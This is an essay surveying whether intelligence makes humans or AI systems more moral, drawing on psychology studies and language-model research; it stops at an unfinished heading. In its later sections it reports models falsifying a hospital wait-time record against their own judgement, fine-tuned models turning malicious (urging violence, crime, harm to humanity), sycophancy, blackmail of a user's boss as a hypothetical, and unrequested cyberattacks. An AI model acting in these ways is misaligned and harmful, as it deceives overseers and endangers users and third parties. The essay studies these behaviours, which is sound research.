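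All these arguments treat intelligence and motives as separate. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies this for both animals and language models. He agrees that AI has no evolved drive to dominate. A living thing's basic values come from its constant need to feed and repair itself to survive. An AI system has no such need and gets its goals from its users.

But he also argues that an intelligent system needs values because of the *frame problem*. Nobody can examine every possible consequence of every possible action. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2,000</sup> possibilities. The system must therefore ignore almost everything, and it needs values to pick out what is relevant. An animal's senses do this by drawing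 its attention to food and danger.

Heylighen argues that language models solve the problem by learning from human text which continuations are plausible. Most writers write what their readers will find acceptable, so plausible continuations tend to be morally acceptable as well as true. He says a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a sensible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

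The frame problem shows that an intelligent system needs some way of ranking its options, but the ranking doesn't have to be moral. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves. They rank positions by the estimated chance of winning, with no concern for the opponent's welfare. People with bad goals also narrow their options, as when a thief planning a burglary ignores most of what could happen.

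Heylighen also uses the frame problem to argue against the idea that AI systems would seek power. He points out that no system could list every obstacle to making paperclips, such as termites or sunspots, let alone remove them all. But a system could recognize that people might switch it off without having a complete list.

Heylighen's claim about human text is more specific, and researchers can test it by measuring how models behave. But his argument uses human data selectively, as the optimist's does. Human writing contains ambition, revenge and fraud as well as kindness, so if models absorb human values from text, they could also absorb the desire for power that he says they lack. He believes that writers' wish to be acceptable to readers filters most of this out, but novels and history books describe many successful schemes. He also accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might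 look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and says that developers must train models to refuse such steps.

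## Why intelligence might make people more moral, and whether the reasons apply to AI

If intelligence improves people's conduct, whether it would also improve a machine's depends on the mechanism. Researchers and philosophers have proposed at least six. Three of them, patience, understanding other minds and learning local norms quickly, mostly help people pursue goals they already have. Two others, showing off ability through generosity and having good lawful alternatives to crime, matter only to someone with a certain position in society. The sixth, reasoning about consistency, might change a person's final goals. If it could do that without help from human motives, it would work on any mind able to reason.

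### Patience and self-control

Most people would rather have a reward today than the same reward next month. Psychologists measure this preference, called *delay discounting*, with choices such as $20 now or $30 in a month. One common formula is

value now = reward/(1 + *k* × delay)

where *k* is the person's discount rate. With the delay in months, someone whose *k* is 0.5 would find the two offers equally good, because 30/1.5 = 20. A less patient person has a higher *k* and takes the $20.

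Impatience can make crime attractive because the gain usually comes before the punishment. In the earlier example, a theft brought in £1,000 at an expected cost of £2,500. If that cost comes two years later, someone with a *k* of 0.1 values it at 2,500/3.4, or about £735, so the theft seems worthwhile. Someone with a *k* of 0.02 values it at about £1,689, which is more than the theft brings in. The more patient person therefore has a reason not to steal even if they care no more about the victim.

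More intelligent people are more patient on average. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and how steeply people discount delayed rewards, with no sign that researchers had left contrary results unpublished. The link was weaker in studies where chance decided which rewards participants received. According to the review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, later large studies found correlations of similar size, about 0.17 to 0.31.

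One explanation is that intelligent people are better at keeping a future reward in mind while ignoring a tempting one. The review describes a study of 99 people in which intelligence no longer predicted patience once the researchers accounted for mental control and the habit of thinking about the future.

Patience probably explains only a small part of any link between intelligence and morality. If patience had a correlation of 0.3 with good conduct, and intelligence affected conduct only through patience, the correlation between intelligence and conduct would be 0.23 × 0.3, or about 0.07. Patience also doesn't seem to be related to kindness. In a study of 5,888 people that the review cites, discounting had no relationship with agreeableness.

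A machine may have no evolved impatience to overcome, but how far ahead it plans will depend on its goals. If a goal will take years to reach, patience could keep the machine well behaved for a long time. As with the selfish planner, though, this would last only while good conduct remained the best way to reach the goal.

### Understanding other minds

Before people can comfort a friend, they have to notice that the friend is upset. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think, want and feel *theory of mind*. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Children with a better theory of mind helped, comforted and cooperated with others more, with an average correlation of 0.19.

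Children who understand other people's minds better also tend to lie more. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found an average correlation of 0.23. That is about as strong as the correlation between understanding others and helping them. The small gap between the two averages means little because they come from different sets of studies. Some lies are kind, such as praising a disappointing present.

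A liar has to create a false belief in someone else's mind, so theory of mind could well be a cause of lying. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes an experiment that tested this. The experiment began with a hide-and-seek task to find children who hadn't yet started to lie.

In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were just under four. Children who understood that people can want different things, and can lack knowledge, went on to lie more. Understanding that people can hold false beliefs did not predict later lying, which is surprising if lying depends on creating such beliefs. Children who were better at holding back an impulse also went on to lie more,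 presumably because a liar has to hold back the truth, so self-control can help people lie as well as be honest.

The link between theory of mind and helping may not last beyond childhood. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, an unfamiliar experimenter asked participants to do an extra task and told them it was optional. Better theory of mind was associated with more helping in children but less in adolescents.

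A result from Guo and colleagues suggests that noticing a need may not be enough to make people help unless they also react to it emotionally. They measured the Chinese students' mindfulness, meaning calm attention to the present. Among students low in mindfulness, those one SD higher in intelligence scored about 0.26 SDs higher for helpfulness. Among students high in mindfulness, those one SD higher in intelligence scored about 0.11 SDs lower, and intelligence was no longer significantly linked to empathy. Guo and colleagues suggest that calm, accepting people feel less distress when they see suffering, and so have less urge to act. This explanation is tentative, because they had predicted the opposite result.

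An AI system could understand people very well and use that understanding to comfort them or to defraud them. If it already wanted to help, greater intelligence should make its help more effective. Ahlskog cites a study by Bar-Tal and others in which more intelligent people gave better help, but not more of it. We would expect that result if intelligence made people better at helping without making them want to help more.

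### Learning local norms

Intelligent people may also learn more quickly what those around them approve of. That would explain why the brightest Minnesota students changed most at college, and why intelligence was more strongly correlated with trust among people from secure homes. This kind of learning improves conduct only where the local norms are good, since a bright recruit at a corrupt firm soon learns whom to bribe.

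People also need a reason to follow the norms they have learned. One reason is fear of exclusion, which may motivate intelligent people less. Millet (2007), in *Prenatal Testosterone, Personality, and Economic Behavior*, argues that belonging to a group matters partly because it is hard to obtain resources alone. More able people manage better alone, so standing out is less risky for them.

Millet reports four studies of consumer behaviour that support this. In one, participants rated on a 7-point scale how likely a 17-year-old boy was to go to a film that everyone else wanted to see. The average rating was 6.13 among those who had read that he was not at all intelligent and 3.62 among those who had read that he was very intelligent. That study measured beliefs about intelligent people, not their behaviour, and choosing an unpopular film is very different from breaking a moral rule. But if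 Millet is right, intelligence could make people better at learning norms and less afraid of breaking them.

Language models learn many norms from text, so norm learning applies to AI as well as to people. The fear of being excluded from a group does not, because a model doesn't depend on a group for food. Developers can train a model to follow norms, but its good conduct then depends on that training and on which norms they chose.

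Learning norms can also change people's final goals. Children who at first tell the truth to avoid trouble may come to value honesty for its own sake. But this seems to happen partly because they are attached to the people who teach them. A machine might learn the same rules without coming to value them.

### Generosity as a signal of ability

An intelligent person might also give more because generosity advertises ability. According to *costly signalling theory*, an expensive action is reliable evidence of a hidden quality if it costs less to people who have the quality. The condition is

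cost to an able person < benefit of seeming able < cost to a less able person

Suppose a reputation for ability is worth £40. A £50 gift might feel like a loss of only £30 to an able person, who can easily earn the money back, but like a loss of £50 to someone less able. Only the able person gains by giving, so observers can infer ability from the gift.

Millet and a colleague, Siegfried Dewitte, tested whether generous people are more intelligent. Students believed they were playing in groups of four, but a computer controlled the other players. Each player had 40 points and chose how many to put into a common fund. If the fund reached 100 points, every player got 40 points back, and if it fell short, they lost what they had put in. A fair share was therefore 25 points. Before joining in, participants watched the group miss the target by 5 points and then by 2.

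Of the 169 students in the analysis, 42 paid more than their share of 25. They averaged 33.07 on a reasoning test, compared with 29.32 for the 59 who paid exactly their share and 29.84 for the 68 who paid less. These gaps are about half a standard deviation, though the gap between the most and least generous groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The generous students also reacted faster in a task with four possible responses, and reaction speed is another rough measure of intelligence.

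Paying extra in this game isn't necessarily generous. Raising a payment from 25 to 30 costs 5 points and earns 40 if it gets the fund to its target. A selfish player should therefore do it if it raises the chance of success by more than 12.5 percentage points. After two near misses, a clever selfish player might well expect an increase that large.

Millet and Dewitte recognized this problem and ran a second study. They asked 125 students to rank ways of dividing imaginary points with a stranger they would never meet. The third who most favoured the altruistic options averaged 30.90 on the reasoning test, compared with 28.36 for the third who favoured them least. But the altruistic options required little sacrifice. In the example Millet gives, the altruistic option gave the participant 500 points and the stranger 550. An equal split also gave the participant 500, and the participant's best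 option gave them only 550.

The two studies are reasonable evidence that intelligence correlates with some forms of generosity. They don't show that the generosity was a signal of ability, because they didn't test whether anyone noticed it, inferred ability from it or rewarded it. Millet's explanation is evolutionary, so people might have inherited the tendency and might show it even when nobody is watching, but a machine would not have inherited it.

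A machine would also have little use for such a signal, because developers can test its ability directly and learn more from a set of hard problems than from a donation. It might still benefit from seeming trustworthy, but that would be ordinary prudence, the same reason players cooperate in repeated games.

### Better lawful options

The more someone can earn from lawful work, the less they stand to gain from crime. Suppose crime pays £20 an hour after allowing for the risk of punishment. Someone who could earn £15 an hour lawfully would gain from it, and someone who could earn £30 would lose, even if both faced the same punishment.

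But ability can also make crime more profitable. If the person who could earn £30 lawfully is selfish and could make £40 from fraud, their better job prospects would not be enough to keep them honest. The mechanism works only where lawful work rewards ability more than crime does.

The evidence that intelligent people are more honest because they have better options is indirect. Millet cites research in which children's intelligence predicted their later social and economic success better than their parents' characteristics did. This suggests that intelligent people have better options, but not that those options make them more honest. A more direct test would compare the honesty of equally intelligent people with different job prospects.

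An AI system that earns no wages can still have lawful and unlawful ways of reaching its goal. If its developer gives it the data and computing power it needs for a task, it gains little by stealing more. But if it has a goal that no one would let it pursue, even generous resources for approved tasks won't remove its incentive to act unlawfully. Greater ability would also give it more unlawful options, such as breaking into other computers.

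### Reasoning that widens concern

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that reasoning tends to widen moral concern. People who live in a group have to justify their actions to one another. "It benefits me" won't persuade anybody else, so people look for reasons that others could accept, such as a rule that everyone's interests count equally. Someone who applies that rule to neighbours but not to foreigners has to explain the difference, and may be unable to. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may carry people further than they intended to go.

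The psychologist Steven Pinker developed the idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Scores on tests of abstract reasoning rose greatly during the twentieth century, and Pinker suggests that better reasoning made it easier for people to step outside their own point of view. He treats this as one of several causes of a long decline in violence. But trade, wealth and government changed over the same period, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the decline was due to better reasoning.

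The studies of individuals offer little support for the idea. In the Australian study, benevolence correlated with verbal knowledge but not with abstract reasoning, and in the British studies, more intelligent people endorsed care and equality less. However, these studies tested reasoning ability and didn't measure how often people reason about morality.

The core of the consistency argument has four steps:

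1. My pain is bad.
2. It is bad because of how it feels, not because it is mine.
3. Your pain feels much the same.
4. Therefore, your pain is bad too.

An egoist can reject the first step. They can want their own pain to stop without claiming that it is bad in a way that should matter to others. Two people who both want the last seat on a bus are in conflict, but neither is inconsistent. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who favoured impartial ethics, accepted that this kind of argument fails against an egoist who says only that they ought to pursue their own happiness, though it works against one who also says that their happiness is good from an impartial point of view.

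Consistency alone rules out very little. Suppose an agent compares three outcomes two at a time: nobody suffers, a stranger suffers, or the agent suffers. If it always prefers one outcome to the other, there are eight possible patterns of preference. Two are circular, so an agent with either could keep paying to swap one outcome for another and end up where it started. The other six are consistent, and they include the preferences of a sadist who most wants the stranger to suffer.

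So the argument needs a starting concern, held for a reason that also applies to others. A father who hates his daughter's pain because pain is terrible has a reason to care about other children's pain. If he hates it only because she is his daughter, he can ignore other children's pain without contradicting himself. Even a concern that could extend to others may not, because someone who cares about dogs but not pigs can become consistent by caring about pigs or by ceasing to care about dogs.

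Singer's account also starts with people who need to justify themselves to others. A machine powerful enough to act without anyone's agreement would have no practical need to look for reasons others could accept.

Followers of David Hume would expect these limits. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason cannot motivate anyone by itself. It can show people how to get what they want, or that a desire rests on a false belief, but it changes their desires only by drawing on other desires. On this view, Singer's argument persuades people because nearly all of them already have some sympathy for others, and many dislike having no good answer to an accusation of unfairness. A machine with neither motive could understand every step of the argument without changing its behavior.

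A moral realist can reply that reason does more than keep preferences consistent. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. His preferences can be consistent, yet they seem irrational, because the day of the week has no bearing on how bad agony is. If his indifference is irrational, indifference to a stranger's agony might be too. A good reasoner could then discover, without first feeling sympathy, that other people's pain matters.

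This reply works only if discovering such a truth would also move the reasoner to act on it. Some realists think a person could know that cruelty is wrong and not care. If they are right, the same could be true of a machine.

The human studies can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect moral arguments to persuade people who already have some concern for others. People with very little concern are a better test, and the studies of psychopathy gave little reason to think that intelligence makes up for its absence. A realist can answer that those people hadn't reasoned well enough, but would then have to say how much reasoning is enough.

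Consistency alone won't make a mind moral if it starts with no concern for anyone. An optimist about such a mind has to assume that moral realism is true and that recognizing moral truths motivates action. A developer can rely on weaker assumptions by training a system to care about suffering in general and letting better reasoning extend that concern. But the system might extend it further than the developer wanted, or resolve an inconsistency by caring less.

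| Mechanism | What it needs in order to improve conduct | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Patience and self-control | A long-term goal that good conduct serves | Conditional |
| Understanding other minds | A wish to help the people it understands | Conditional |
| Learning local norms | Good norms and a reason to follow them | Conditional |
| Generosity as a signal of ability | Observers who can't easily test ability, and a benefit from impressing them | No, while developers can test ability directly |
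| Better lawful options | A lawful route to the goal that works better than the unlawful ones | Conditional |
| Consistency, on Hume's view | An existing concern that rests on a general reason | Conditional |
| Consistency, on the realist view | Moral truths that reasoning can discover and that motivate whoever discovers them | Yes, if such truths exist |

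## Moral judgement and conduct in models trained on human text

Most of these mechanisms improve conduct only in a mind that already has some concern for others or some reason to cooperate. Language models did not evolve such motives, but they learn from text written by people who have them. A model might therefore acquire something like the human link between intelligence and morality, however weak that link is.

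### How a human link could enter a model

A *coupling* is a reliable link between ability and moral judgement or conduct in a given kind of mind. A language model could get one from its training text, from the characters it learns to imitate, or from its developer.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. It predicts better if it can tell what sort of person is writing. Suppose 80 percent of doctors who write about a certain drug warn of its dangers, compared with 40 percent of other writers. If the expertise in a text's opening makes it 90 percent likely that a doctor wrote it, the model should give a warning a probability of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 percent. Wherever expertise and concern for others are correlated in the training text, a model that continues a text expertly will also tend to sound concerned.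 But text is a poor record of conduct. A fraudster's letters read much like an honest person's, so a model could learn much more about how decent people write than about how they behave.

A model can continue a text in the voice of a nurse, a con artist or a cartoon villain, each with its own set of traits. A chatbot usually writes as another character, the helpful assistant. If helpful experts in human writing are usually kind, a developer who trains a model to be a helpful expert may get some kindness without training for it. However, human writing also contains many brilliant villains.

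In post-training, developers give the model examples of good answers, reward answers that people or other models rate highly, and correct faults that testers find. As in the earlier example of two developers, differences in this work can produce a correlation between intelligence and morality across models. That correlation would disappear if developers stopped doing this work, but a link formed in pretraining could remain.

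### Knowing, judging and acting

Researchers can test what a model knows about human morality by asking whether most people disapprove of falsifying records, and they can test whether it judges as people do by asking what someone in a particular situation ought to do. Neither test shows whether the model will falsify records when it is responsible for keeping them.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, compared models' judgements with their actions. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. A bonus for waits under 30 minutes pays for three jobs, including hers. When asked which option Dana should choose, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model anyone can download, picked the option of reporting 38 minutes. When told that it was Dana, the model entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

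More capable models clearly know more about human morality. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then correlated these scores with the models' results on safety and ethics benchmarks. The title refers to passing off capability gains as safety gains. A positive correlation in the table means that more capable models scored as safer.

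| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoids stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
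| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. ETHICS had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability, so it measures general capability at least as well as a typical capability test does. The two benchmarks closest to conduct, MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy, correlated negatively with capability. Ren and colleagues' list of dubious intuitive arguments includes the claim that smarter AI will be more moral because smarter people are. In their data, the claim holds for moral knowledge but not for these two measures of behaviour.

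The negative results are less certain than the positive ones. With only 26 models, the true correlation for MACHIAVELLI could plausibly lie between about −0.74 and −0.14, and the models' scores on it differed little. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have trained their best models to flatter users less.

### Agreement with human moral judgements

The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million decisions, from people in 233 countries and territories, about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put similar dilemmas to 52 models. For each of nine factors, such as age, legality and the number of lives at stake, they calculated how much it changed the chance of being spared. If humans were spared 80 percent of the time and pets 20 percent, for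 example, the score for species would be 0.6. They then measured how far each model's nine scores lay from the human ones:

distance = √((*m*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>1</sub>)² + … + (*m*<sub>9</sub> − *h*<sub>9</sub>)²)

Here *m* is the model's score on a factor and *h* is the human score. A model that differed from people by 0.3 on every factor would be at a distance of 0.9.

Among models that anyone can download, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, and those with 1 to 3 billion had distances of 1.2 to 1.5. Newer versions were not consistently closer. The distance for Google's smallest Gemma model rose from 1.1 to 1.2 and then to 2.0 over successive versions, and most of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models were slightly further from people than the older GPT-4.

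Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 models and versions of models, with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. The best-fitting curve was

distance ∝ size<sup>−0.10</sup>

A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance between the model and people by about 21 percent (10<sup>−0.10</sup> ≈ 0.79). Halving the distance would require a model about 1,000 times larger. Reasoning models were closer to people than other models of the same size, by about 30 percent at 1 billion parameters but only about 9 percent at 100 billion.

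This is fairly strong evidence that larger models agree more with people about these dilemmas, but agreeing with people doesn't make a model good. The human participants tended to spare fit people over unfit people and high-status people over low-status people. Some Claude models had the opposite preferences, which increased their measured distance from human judgement. Yet many people wouldn't consider it a moral failing to ignore or reverse a bias towards high-status people.

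The result also depends on the questions and on which people provide the comparison. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used dilemmas based on the moral foundations and compared models with a representative sample of American adults. For all the major developers, larger and more capable models differed more from the human average. Most models gave more weight than the Americans did to the foundations that liberals emphasize and less to those that conservatives emphasize. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model could agree with most of the world about saving more lives and disagree with the average American about loyalty. The American result comes from only one sample of people, so it needs repeating.

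### Whether safety training explains the link

Myers and Everett accept that, among models now in use, the more capable ones agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety work, such as rewarding answers that people approve of, and say that an equally capable model without such training would not agree to the same extent.

The best test would compare models before and after post-training. Takemoto's data can't provide this comparison because Takemoto favoured post-trained models. Models that have had only pretraining, called *base models*, often answer such questions unreliably. Release date made no difference once Takemoto accounted for size, which suggests that improvements in training methods were not responsible. But 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to show much.

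On moral knowledge, the evidence goes against Myers and Everett. Ren and colleagues also analysed 27 base models and report that their findings generally changed little. Among base models, capability correlated at 0.70 with TruthfulQA scores and at −0.66 with Sycophancy scores, so both the good trend and the bad one were present before post-training.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of seven models, each in a base and a post-trained version. They recorded a model's activity as it processed scenarios about a moral theme, such as care, and subtracted its average activity on other scenarios. The difference gave them a "care" direction. When the models processed Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral theme, these directions separated the themes much as human readers did. Pushing a model's activity along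 a direction also changed its moral answers predictably. Yu and colleagues conclude that this structure forms in pretraining and that post-training then reorganises parts of it. However, a model can distinguish loyalty from fairness without valuing either.

Myers and Everett have better support on conduct. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 248 scenarios like Dana's with the help of two other AI models. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening. Meta's post-trained version of its 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model also acted against its own judgement, but three other small models showed no detectable gap between judgement and action. One of these was Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 made by post-training the same Llama-3.1 base model, so only post-training can explain why it differed from Meta's version.

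The method may exaggerate the gap between judgement and conduct, since the models could reason before judging but had to choose an action with a single letter. When the two models with a gap reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved closer to their judgements. But the lack of reasoning can't fully explain the gap, because OLMo-3's was smaller in versions of the scenarios that removed the pressure and kept the same format. Reasoning also did not always make conduct kinder. In scenarios where obeying a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, it made OLMo-3 more likely to obey.

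Leaving out safety training does not by itself seem to make a model malicious. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had learned to be helpful but had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7 percent for misalignment, meaning malicious, illegal or unethical answers. Those answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general pattern of malice. Myers and Everett's claim is therefore too strong for moral knowledge, which models acquire from text anyway, and more plausible for conduct, though the clearest evidence on conduct comes from small models. There is still no comparison of how closely base and post-trained models agree with human judgements across many model sizes.

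### Emergent misalignment

It can be easy to change a language model's conduct without changing its ability, which suggests that the two are not tightly coupled. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident in 2025 when they *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialized set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it called for the eradication of humanity and suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

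Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the measured size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only 6 percent on 48 questions they had registered in advance. In a control experiment, they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have responded more to the bad intent the examples implied than to the code.

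Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and other subjects. After learning to give bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The helpful-only version, which had no safety training, was just as susceptible.

#### How much ability survives

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured ability and conduct together. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on subjects outside the training data. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

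shift = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people 20 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 44 percent after, the shift would be 0.24/0.80, or 0.3.

| Model | Average shift towards bad behaviour | Change in capability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
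| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Capability here is the average score on three tests, which cover science, arithmetic and instruction following. It changed by less than two points in six of the eight models, yet four of those six behaved much worse. Fine-tuning on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect on conduct, so the harmful content caused the worse behaviour. All the models also gave fewer coherent answers, some far fewer, so the damage was not limited to morals. Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted only because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

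Other researchers have found the effect less reliable. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, replicated it in GPT-4o, but when they fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both training runs. Both models had more than 200 billion parameters, and across all the models, larger ones were more susceptible (*r* = 0.67). Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relation with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters and most of their datasets contained something other than code. Insecure code is a weaker trigger than bad advice, so it may need a larger model to have an effect.

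If Schreiber and Goldstein are right about the effect of size, the models that know the most about human morality are also among the easiest to misalign. They also found that models that initially behaved better deteriorated more. But their results are partly reassuring, because the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping the training early therefore preserved at least 90 percent of that skill with no detectable misalignment. Repair can also be quick, as Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment from insecure code.

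#### Learned characters

One explanation for why training on flawed code can make a model recommend crime is that the model already has a character who would do both. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into 2.1 million simpler features, and searched for those that grew stronger in the misaligned models. One corresponded to toxic characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o respond maliciously, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. After training on bad answers, some reasoning models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

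Nadaf found a similar structure in a model with 14 billion parameters before any harmful fine-tuning. When the model read identical answers attributed to either a reckless or a careful speaker, its internal activity differed, and part of that difference was the same across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers at a rate of up to 45.4 percent. But the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so its effect was not limited to malice. The model had already been through post-training, so the structure may not have come from human text alone.

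These results suggest that moral traits are linked to one another in language models, much as they are in the characters people write about. Human text might also link incompetence with malice, and ability with virtue, since training on wrong answers about mathematics was enough to make a model misaligned. If so, the most obviously wrong answers should cause the most misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more, although this may be partly because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the graders set aside. Together with the security-course experiment, this finding fits a link between different kinds of bad intent better than a link between ability and virtue.

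Even moral traits are only loosely linked to one another, and fine-tuning that makes a model behave badly does not increase every kind of bad behaviour equally. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight kinds of bad behaviour, most often deception.

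### Harm that comes from skill

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice is an artificial way to separate ability from conduct. A more natural test is to observe the conduct of models whose developers have tried to make them behave well. This test can mislead if it counts only the harmful acts a model completes.

Imagine that testers give a weaker and a stronger model the same simulated task, and that the stronger one more often completes a cyberattack that nobody requested. That would look bad for the idea that ability brings restraint, but completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness:

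share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × success rate of attempts

Suppose a weaker and a stronger model each attempted an attack in 40 percent of runs, and the weaker one succeeded in 15 percent of its attempts and the stronger one in 70 percent. The weaker model would complete the attack in 6 percent of runs and the stronger one in 28 percent, although they were equally willing to attempt it. Testers would have to count failed attempts as well to find out whether the stronger model was more willing to attack.

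## Cooperation in games as language models reason more

Economic games largely avoid this problem because cooperating takes no more skill than defecting. They also allow the closest comparison with the human experiments, in which more intelligent players cooperated more in repeated games and, in some studies, less in games played once. Researchers have now given similar games to reasoning models and to models that answer straight away.

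### Generous and extortionate partners

The most recent comparison is *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In it, models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, disguised as a choice between two investment projects. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other got 2.

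The researchers told the models that their partners came from an online pool, but every partner followed a script. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate one cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating and made sure the model never came out ahead. Partners also differed in their stated reputations and in the facial expressions they showed after each round, giving 18 conditions. Three models that answer straight away (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) each played 702 games, and three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) each played 180.

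The reasoning models cooperated in 91.2 percent of rounds with generous partners and 17.7 percent with extortionate ones. Their overall cooperation rates ranged from 52 to 57 percent, compared with 43 to 57 percent for the older models, so the reasoning models were no less cooperative on average.

Only Google's newer model was more responsive to its partners than its predecessor. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how strongly the partner's strategy affected play, Google's model rose from 0.32 to 0.86, while Anthropic's stayed at about 0.95 and OpenAI's fell from 0.72 to 0.69. People who played the same game scored 0.18, partly because people differ more from one another.

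De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, often because they copied an uncooperative partner even though this earned them less. The reasoning models always cooperated. This shows that they could work out which choice earned more, but a completely selfish player would also have cooperated every time.

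Extra thinking during the game can't explain much of that improvement. With thinking turned down to the minimum, the reasoning models still cooperated in all but one round of the harmony game. They also differ from the older models in size and training, and the researchers asked them to explain every decision, which they didn't ask the older models to do in the main experiment.

The last round of the prisoner's dilemma tests selfishness best because the partner can no longer retaliate. The table pools last-round results from games with generous partners.

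| Developer | Older model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% cooperated | 100% |
| Google | 73% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 72% | 0% |

Among people, 52 percent cooperated. GPT-5.2 defected every time, even in conditions where it had rated its partner as very likely to cooperate.

### When helping costs nothing

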